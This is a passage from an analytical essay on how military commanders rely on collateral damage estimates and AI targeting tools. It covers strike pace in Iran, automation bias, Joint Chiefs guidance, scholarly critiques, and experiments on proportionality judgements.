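minutes per decision = 1,440 × people on duty ÷ targets per day

The Pentagon has not disclosed how many people approved strikes on Iran, so the table's staffing numbers are all assumptions. The table also assumes that someone fills each post around the clock, does nothing else, and decides on one target at a time. The rate of 1,000 targets a day is the reported minimum for the first day. The rate of about 414 is the daily average for the following 29 days, which had 12,000 targets in total. The last column uses 10,000 because David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a war with China could involve thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day.

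| People on duty (assumed) | 1,000 targets a day | 414 targets a day | 10,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 17 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 35 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 23 | 33 minutes | 80 minutes | 3.3 minutes |

Deptula recalled that early in the war in Afghanistan, the four-star general in charge of Central Command had to approve every bomb. At the pace of the first day in Iran, a general working around the clock would have had 86 seconds for each target. Staff had 33 minutes for the rushed strike on Baghdad's Mansur district in 2003, and giving each target in Iran that much time would have required 23 people working at once. The four-hour engineering review that Dahlgren offered for Bugsplat would have required 167 reviewers on duty at once.

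These figures are too pessimistic for targets that staffs approved before the war. One commander working on the list of 1,000 targets for eight hours a day over 30 days could have spent 14.4 minutes on each. Semafor reported that people would also have reviewed the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours. Ten reviewers on duty for the full 48 hours would have had about 29 minutes per target, or half that in 24 hours. But Bloomberg's sources said that the pace did reduce the time for additional confirmations.

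Lack of time does not fully explain Minab either. If looking up a site on a map that shows schools takes two minutes, one person could check 1,000 targets in about 33 hours, or just over four working days. The staff would have needed a copy of the map on a secure network, since typing secret targets into a public website could reveal them, but that is not difficult to arrange. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Torpey, and no one from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the site before the launch.

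Deptula doubts that tools for finding civilians would be useful in a war with China, where he expects the main targets to be military infrastructure and commanders in deep bunkers. A Defense Department official who spoke anonymously to the same magazine was more worried, saying that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course and that relying on speed makes the risk to civilians much higher. Jamming could also affect the estimate itself, because a hazard radius includes an allowance for the weapon's usual error and will be too small if jamming makes that error much larger.

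### Who deliberates when a machine supplies the inputs

Automatic checks could give people more time for the targets that need it. Suppose that 5 targets on a list of 1,000 are really schools, clinics or homes. An automatic check flags 90 percent of these mistakes and, wrongly, 5 percent of the sound targets. It will produce about 54 flags, of which four or five are real. At 20 minutes each, people can examine all the flags in 18 hours of work, compared with more than 330 hours for the whole list. (All the inputs here are invented, including the error rates.)

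Mistakes could remain among the other 946 targets. If the check misses each mistake independently, there is about a 41 percent chance that at least one gets through. Staff will be less likely to find it if they treat the absence of a flag as proof that someone has examined the target. Some users apparently made that assumption at Minab, where no such check existed.

After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. Such software is useful for checking the inputs to an estimate, but it also changes who makes the judgements. An engineer or a headquarters may decide, months before a strike, which records the software compares, how old a record may be, and how large an inconsistency must be to be flagged. These decisions affect every target on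 the list. The analyst then mostly confirms or rejects what the software has found.

AI systems can also supply invented inputs. Torpey described a case in which a chatbot gave a special operations analyst false information that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. An invented record may have no source to check, while a stale one at least has a date.

The Washington Institute, in *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, argued that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. That requires information from another source. An intelligence analyst, a weaponeer, a CDE analyst, a lawyer and a commander may all review a target, but if they all rely on the same database label, their five approvals amount to one check. The analyst who looked at Minab in 2019 correctly questioned the label, but the note was still in the other system when the missiles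 were launched.

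## How far commanders rely on the estimate

Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to catch outdated records, a check it did not make. Commanders can similarly rely on a collateral damage estimate in place of something they would otherwise have to find out, decide or explain. This reliance takes four forms, each of which would show up differently in a commander's behaviour.

| Form of reliance | What the commander does | What an observer would see |
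|---|---|---|
| Information | Learns how many civilians a strike may hurt, and weighs that with everything else | Decisions vary with the target's value and with news that came in after the estimate |
| Permission | Checks whether the rules allow approval at this level | With a limit of 10, estimates of 2 and 9 get the same treatment, but 10 and 11 do not |
| Record | Keeps the estimate as proof of having taken care | Staff depart from the estimate less often when they know someone will keep the file |
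| Substitute | Takes the estimate as the answer to whether the harm is excessive | A low estimate leads to approval even if the target is worth very little |

An observer who saw only the final decision could easily confuse permission with substitution. In the earlier example of a lookout in an apartment block, the estimate was 8 and the cutoff was 10. A commander who uses the estimate as a substitute approves the strike because 8 is below 10, while one who uses it as permission concludes only that the decision can be made locally, and may still refuse to harm eight people for the sake of one lookout. A researcher would have to keep the estimate at 8 and change the target to tell the two apart.

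One commander may rely on the same estimate in several ways within a few minutes. Even a commander who uses it only as information can mistake a rough figure for an exact one. How far commanders should trust the figure depends on its accuracy, and the military has not done the calibration needed to measure that.

### Dunlap's two remarks

In a Seattle Times article in February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, Brigadier General Charles Dunlap, the senior Air Force lawyer at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, called programs like Bugsplat great tools. But he saw war as an art in which some things exist only in a commander's mind, "so we can't abdicate to computers these kinds of decisions". At the same time, he said the software would record the options commanders had faced, and that those who deviated from the tools "will need to be able to explain themselves later on".

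The two remarks are compatible in principle, since a commander can make a decision and then explain it, but in practice they are in tension. Suppose the estimate for a strike on a radio post is 2 casualties, but the commander suspects that a market has filled the nearby houses with visitors.

| Choice | If the suspicion is wrong | If the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the low estimate and strike | The strike succeeds and no one asks questions | Civilians die, and the commander can point to the estimate |
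| Depart from it and wait | The target may escape, and the commander has to explain why | The commander has spared the visitors, but may be unable to prove it |

Following the estimate is safer for the commander's career whether the estimate is high or low, but it is safer for civilians only when the estimate is high. A commander who strikes despite a high estimate has to justify it, while one who refuses can cite the number. A duty to explain departures therefore restrains commanders when the estimate is high and discourages extra caution when it is low. If Larry Lewis is right that the estimates are more often too low than too high, this discouragement of caution matters a good deal. Asking commanders to give reasons for following an estimate, as well as for departing from it, would reduce the imbalance, but staffs on urgent strikes may not have time for this.

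An estimate recorded before a strike also has a proper legal use, because it is good evidence of what the commander expected. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, a 2021 article by three writers who had served in military operations, explains that proportionality depends on what an attacker knew or should have known beforehand, not on how many people the strike killed. The estimate is misleading, however, if the commander had a serious doubt that nobody wrote down.

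### What the instructions ask of commanders

In their 2009 rules, the Joint Chiefs of Staff addressed Dunlap's concern about abdication. They described the standard method as "a balance of science and art" and told analysts and commanders not to treat its values as "ground truth". The available data limit the science, they wrote, and even good data cannot always account for a changing battlefield. They expected staff to adjust the result using their own experience and current intelligence. They also called estimates "perishable", meaning that one made in the morning might be worthless by the afternoon.

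The 2015 edition kept the warning but made the method more central to the legal judgement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the heads of the major commands "must apply" the method when they evaluate proportionality and military necessity. The 2009 edition had already described the method as an aid in assessing proportionality, but its list of commanders' duties mentioned only applying it to the rules of engagement and to guidance from their superiors.

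Another change went in the opposite direction. In 2009 the method was "a means for a commander to adhere to" the law of war. In 2015 it became a means to "assist" a commander in doing so, a more modest claim. The reasons for these edits are not public, and the change of verb may not mean much. Still, a commander in 2015 had a clearer duty to use the method, with slightly less official assurance that using it meant complying with the law of war.

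A commander required to apply the method must obtain an estimate and consider it, but remains free to reach a different conclusion. Both editions state that the method neither limits nor increases anyone's obligations under the law of war.

An inspector can easily check whether a file contains an estimate. It is much harder to check whether the commander mistook that estimate for the truth, because that depends on what the commander was thinking, perhaps months earlier. An organisation that audits its paperwork will therefore tend to enforce the duty to produce an estimate, and leave it to each commander to heed the warning against treating it as the truth.

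The rules also give some protection to people who follow the approved procedure. When the Joint Chiefs replaced the old manual in 2009, they wrote that the work of analysts who had trained on it since the end of 2005 was "backed by" the new instruction. This probably meant only that the analysts' training still counted, but staff tend to remember such assurances. Commanders could try their own ways of reducing harm, but their staff had to present those results alongside the results of the authorised techniques, so anyone reviewing the strike would see both.

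### The argument that estimates wear down judgement

Some scholars think such warnings cannot work because the problem is the habit of calculating. Emery (2019) argues in "Probabilities Toward Death", a chapter of *War by Algorithm*, that software such as Bugsplat has replaced practical judgement in war with computation. Dorsey makes a related argument about AI systems that advise commanders, treating AI as the next stage in a long trend towards turning legal and ethical judgements into thresholds and statistical models.

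Emery first argues that war is unpredictable and that a probability hides this by making an unknown look like a measurement. Officers come to see the figure as neutral, although people chose the data and assumptions behind it. The brick house example supports his argument, because two permitted readings of the rules gave estimates of 4 and 29 casualties.

A commander who guesses without a worksheet also makes assumptions, but nobody else can inspect them. Uncertainty in the estimate is a better reason to give commanders a range, along with the assumptions that produced it, than to prefer a guess.

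Emery thinks that running the software lets commanders "tick the ethical box" of due care without taking any. His main example is General Tommy Franks, who led the invasion of Iraq. In a story he takes from the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, the estimates showed that 22 of 30 planned attacks on the opening day would each kill more than 30 civilians, or at least 682 in all. Franks reportedly answered, "Go ahead, we're doing all 30."

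Franks's decision is an odd example of surrender to a computer, since deferring to the program would have meant dropping or changing most of the 22 attacks. Emery argues that having the estimates allowed Franks to feel he had taken care. That is possible, but the story doesn't include what Franks weighed or how much planners had already changed the attacks. The decision also may not have been his alone, because strikes estimated to kill more than 30 civilians needed Donald Rumsfeld's approval.

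Emery takes his standard of due care from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who retells an episode from the memoir of Frank Richards, a British private in the First World War. Richards and another soldier were clearing cellars in a French village by throwing bombs into them. Because civilians might be inside, they shouted down first, which would have warned any Germans hiding there. At one cellar they shouted twice, heard nothing and were about to pull the pins when a young woman came up the steps. Her family had been too frightened to answer.

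The comparison shows a weakness in population tables. A table can give the average number of people in a French cellar, but Richards accepted some danger to find out about the people in a particular cellar. A commander who could have sent a drone to look, but used the table because it was quicker, has taken less care than Richards did.

Yet the standard method also requires its users to begin by looking for civilians and civilian objects near the target. The three practitioners writing in Just Security describe the method as central to the military's efforts to avoid collateral damage, and they note that a second drone can watch for passers-by while the first guides the weapon. Their inside experience of the work makes them well informed but also inclined to defend it. They concede that many of these procedures come from campaigns against insurgents and would be unworkable against an enemy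 of similar strength.

People can also mistake following a procedure for taking due care when no computer is involved. Emery mentions American soldiers in Fallujah who broke windows and threw grenades into houses, reasoning that anyone still there after a warning to leave must be a fighter. They treated the warning as proof of due care. This temptation existed before Bugsplat, though the software may have given commanders a more impressive procedure to rely on.

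Another claim is that numbers distance decision-makers from the people who die. Emery traces this to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation where, in the early 1950s, a small group drew circles on maps of Europe and the Soviet Union to show the damage a hydrogen bomb would do. One of them, Jim Lipp, calculated that using such bombs on a European battlefield would kill nearly two million people even in the best circumstances. He was almost sick, and soon left the project. A later generation of analysts discussed tens of millions of deaths quite casually.

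Emery concludes that abstraction numbs people, but Lipp was horrified by the calculation, even though he presumably already knew that hydrogen bombs were terrible. Repetition may numb people more than arithmetic does. A casualty estimate of 12 may shock an officer who is seeing an estimate for the first time, but not one who has seen two hundred. Emery also describes a RAND war game in which players became more cautious once they had to act as political leaders, including some who had called for bold policies in the classroom. Simplified models of war evidently don't always make people callous. Neither example involved real strikes, so they only hint at how people in a targeting cell would react.

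Distance is also supposed to weaken accountability, because a commander can blame the model. Emery and Dunlap predict opposite effects from the same software, and both could be right, since a commander who followed a stored estimate can cite it as an excuse, and others can use it as evidence against one who ignored it. Critics can hold the 22 attacks against Franks only because someone had made the estimates. The worksheets for most strikes remain secret, so commanders are exposed mainly to their own superiors.

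Dorsey is more concerned that commanders who repeatedly accept a system's answer may become less able to judge a situation for themselves. This has some support from medicine, where doctors who had used AI to help detect cancer became worse at detecting it. The parallel with estimates is imperfect because DCiDE doesn't calculate military advantage or decide whether harm is excessive, so a commander who uses it properly still practises that judgement on every strike. The skill would fade only in commanders who had already stopped weighing the expected harm against the military advantage.

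AI changes the argument mostly through speed and scale. Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first number they hear, and automation bias is their tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. A commander who sees an estimate of 4 and then hears that three more families have moved in might raise it only to 8, when someone starting from scratch might put it at 20. A staff with a whole afternoon could notice and correct this. At the pace of the first day in Iran, with 1,000 targets, few would have had time to try. Dorsey warns that the resulting decisions could look justified by an algorithm and still break the law. She accepts that AI tools may sometimes protect civilians, but her note covers only the risks, so it does not settle whether commanders would do better without the tools.

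The Israeli campaign in Gaza is the clearest reported case of an estimate replacing observation. According to Just Security, Israeli forces typically did not watch the homes they were about to bomb to see how many people were inside. For the proportionality analysis they used a rough statistical estimate, which could be well out of date by the time of the strike. On this account, officers may still have asked whether the harm was excessive, but they based their answer on a figure that nobody had checked against the house. That is close to what Emery fears, although the fault lay in failing to observe the homes rather than in having an estimate. An estimate improves the commander's judgement when it prompts staff to check the house, but weakens it if they take it as a reason not to.

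### Judgement without a tool

A defence of estimates also has to consider how well people judge when they have no tool. In *Unreliable protection*, the largest experiment on this question, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable protection*,

 put two wartime scenarios to academics, military officers and members of the public, and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* gives the numbers: 289 researchers in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens.

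Statman and colleagues examined whether people agreed with one another, responded to the relevant facts, and resisted bias. Unlike the public, the academics and officers responded well to those facts, but neither group came reasonably close to agreement among its own members. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American ones. The researchers concluded that the proportionality rule gives civilians unreliable protection even when armies try to obey it.

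*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an experiment in which 331 lawyers and legal academics judged cases of targeted killing, likewise reports that their judgements responded to relevant facts. Kimhi and Kasher (2017) asked 357 Israelis, divided equally among regular combat soldiers, reservists and students, how much force they would use against a "most wanted" terrorist. The answers correlated with religiosity, authoritarian personality and political attitudes, though agreement with the principle of proportionality was the best predictor. These correlations do not show that the traits caused the choices, but a civilian's safety may depend partly on who is on duty.

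Would a common tool make such judgements steadier? Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, told the Israel Democracy Institute that nobody can name the coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of civilian casualties. His description amounts to a formula:

permitted casualties = coefficient × military value

In an invented example, two officers give a target a value of 5, but one has a coefficient of 1 and the other 4. The first would accept up to 5 casualties and the second up to 20. Real officers do not reason this precisely.

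| Casualty estimate | Officer who accepts 5 | Officer who accepts 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Approves | Approves |
| 12 | Refuses | Approves |
| 29 | Refuses | Refuses |

If the true figure is 12, even a perfect estimate leaves the officers as far apart as before, because they disagree about how many lives the target is worth, and a tool cannot settle that. But the two estimates for the brick house are 4 and 29, and switching from one to the other reverses both officers' decisions. Getting analysts to estimate consistently can therefore matter as much as getting commanders to agree. Estimates can steady judgement of the expected harm, as their defenders claim, but not of what counts as excessive.

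This also explains some of the appeal of a cutoff, since a preset number makes approvals consistent without requiring agreement on the coefficient. Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar at the institute, instead argued from the experiment that because there is no agreed number, the law should focus on the process before an attack and the investigation after it.

None of these three experiments tested a collateral damage tool. Participants judged written cases, so the results cannot show whether officers would trust DCiDE too much, too little or about right. Participants also answered individually, whereas a real commander can debate the decision with a lawyer and staff.

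Researchers could easily test this reliance directly by giving officers the same target file, with a photograph suggesting that more people lived in the house than the table assumed. A third of the officers would see no estimate, a third an estimate of 4 and a third an estimate of 29. The researchers would tell half of each group that a reviewer would later read the file. If officers who saw an estimate asked fewer questions about the photograph, they would be relying on the number instead of paying attention to the evidence. If officers who expected a review stayed closer to the estimate, Dunlap's second remark would be undermining his first. With 234 officers, as in the earlier experiment, each of the six groups would have 39 people, enough to detect a large effect but probably not a small one.

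So far, the evidence about real strikes comes largely from what participants have told journalists, and most of it concerns the cutoff. The drone team that felt free to shoot when the estimate was below 10 was treating the number as permission, and perhaps as a substitute for its own judgment. The practitioners writing in Just Security say the estimate helps determine whether an attack would be disproportionate and, if it would not, who may approve it. They wrote that the estimate still helped determine who could approve an attack after the cutoff was removed from doctrine, because the rules of engagement still tied approval to a tolerated level of civilian casualties.

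These accounts show that officers use estimates in different ways, but not how common each use is. The people who talk to reporters or write articles may be unusually critical or proud of the system. A lawyer may also describe how commanders are supposed to use an estimate, while a soldier describes what happens in practice.

### A low result and an analyst's doubt

The forms of reliance lead to different decisions when someone knows something the software has no input for. Suppose the target is the militia headquarters from the earlier example. The nearest house is 100 metres away, a buried bomb has a hazard radius of 44 metres, and the result is "4 low". The staff has classed the headquarters as purely military, so the method does not require a count of the people inside.

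The CDE analyst has watched the previous night's video. A van stopped at the building after dark, and several people carried in what might have been bedding. They could have been fighters, or families looking for shelter, as in the Mosul strike of March 2017. The picture was poor and the drone soon left. The video is not enough evidence to reclassify the building, and the tool has no field for such an uncertain observation. Under the 2015 instruction of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a low result "supports engagement of the desired target", subject to the restrictions on fuze and weapon.

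A commander who uses the estimate as information notices that it covers the neighbours, while the analyst is unsure who is inside the headquarters. The sensible response is to ask how likely it is that families are inside and what it would take to find out. If the analyst thinks there is a one in five chance that 30 civilians are there, and otherwise none, the expected number is 0.2 × 30 = 6, although the real number would be either 0 or 30.

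Half an hour of drone video might reveal them 80 percent of the time if they are there. If the drone sees no one, the chance that they are inside falls to:

(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) = about 0.05

The expected number drops from 6 to about 1.4. If the headquarters will still be there tomorrow, waiting does little harm, and the duty to take feasible precautions probably requires it. If the militia is directing an attack at that moment, the commander may have to decide before the doubt is resolved and compare the lives at risk on both sides.

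For a commander who uses the estimate as permission, "4 low" means that the decision need not go higher. The commander must still decide whether to strike, and a careful one would ask about the bedding. The danger is that a commander will mistake the authority to decide for approval to strike. Because the doubt about the bedding has not changed the result, no rule sends the case to a superior who might ask about it.

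A commander who wants a record for protection already has a file that looks good. Recording an analyst's doubt would make the file look worse if the strike killed families, so the commander has a reason to keep the conversation short and unrecorded, and may go ahead with the strike. If the analyst has already put the doubt in an email, the commander may delay instead, because they would have to explain ignoring it.

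A commander who treats the estimate as a substitute for judgment approves the attack as soon as the result appears. If the analyst mentions the van, the commander replies that the building has already been through the estimation process. Even if families were inside, an investigator who later opened the file would find no mistakes in the worksheet.
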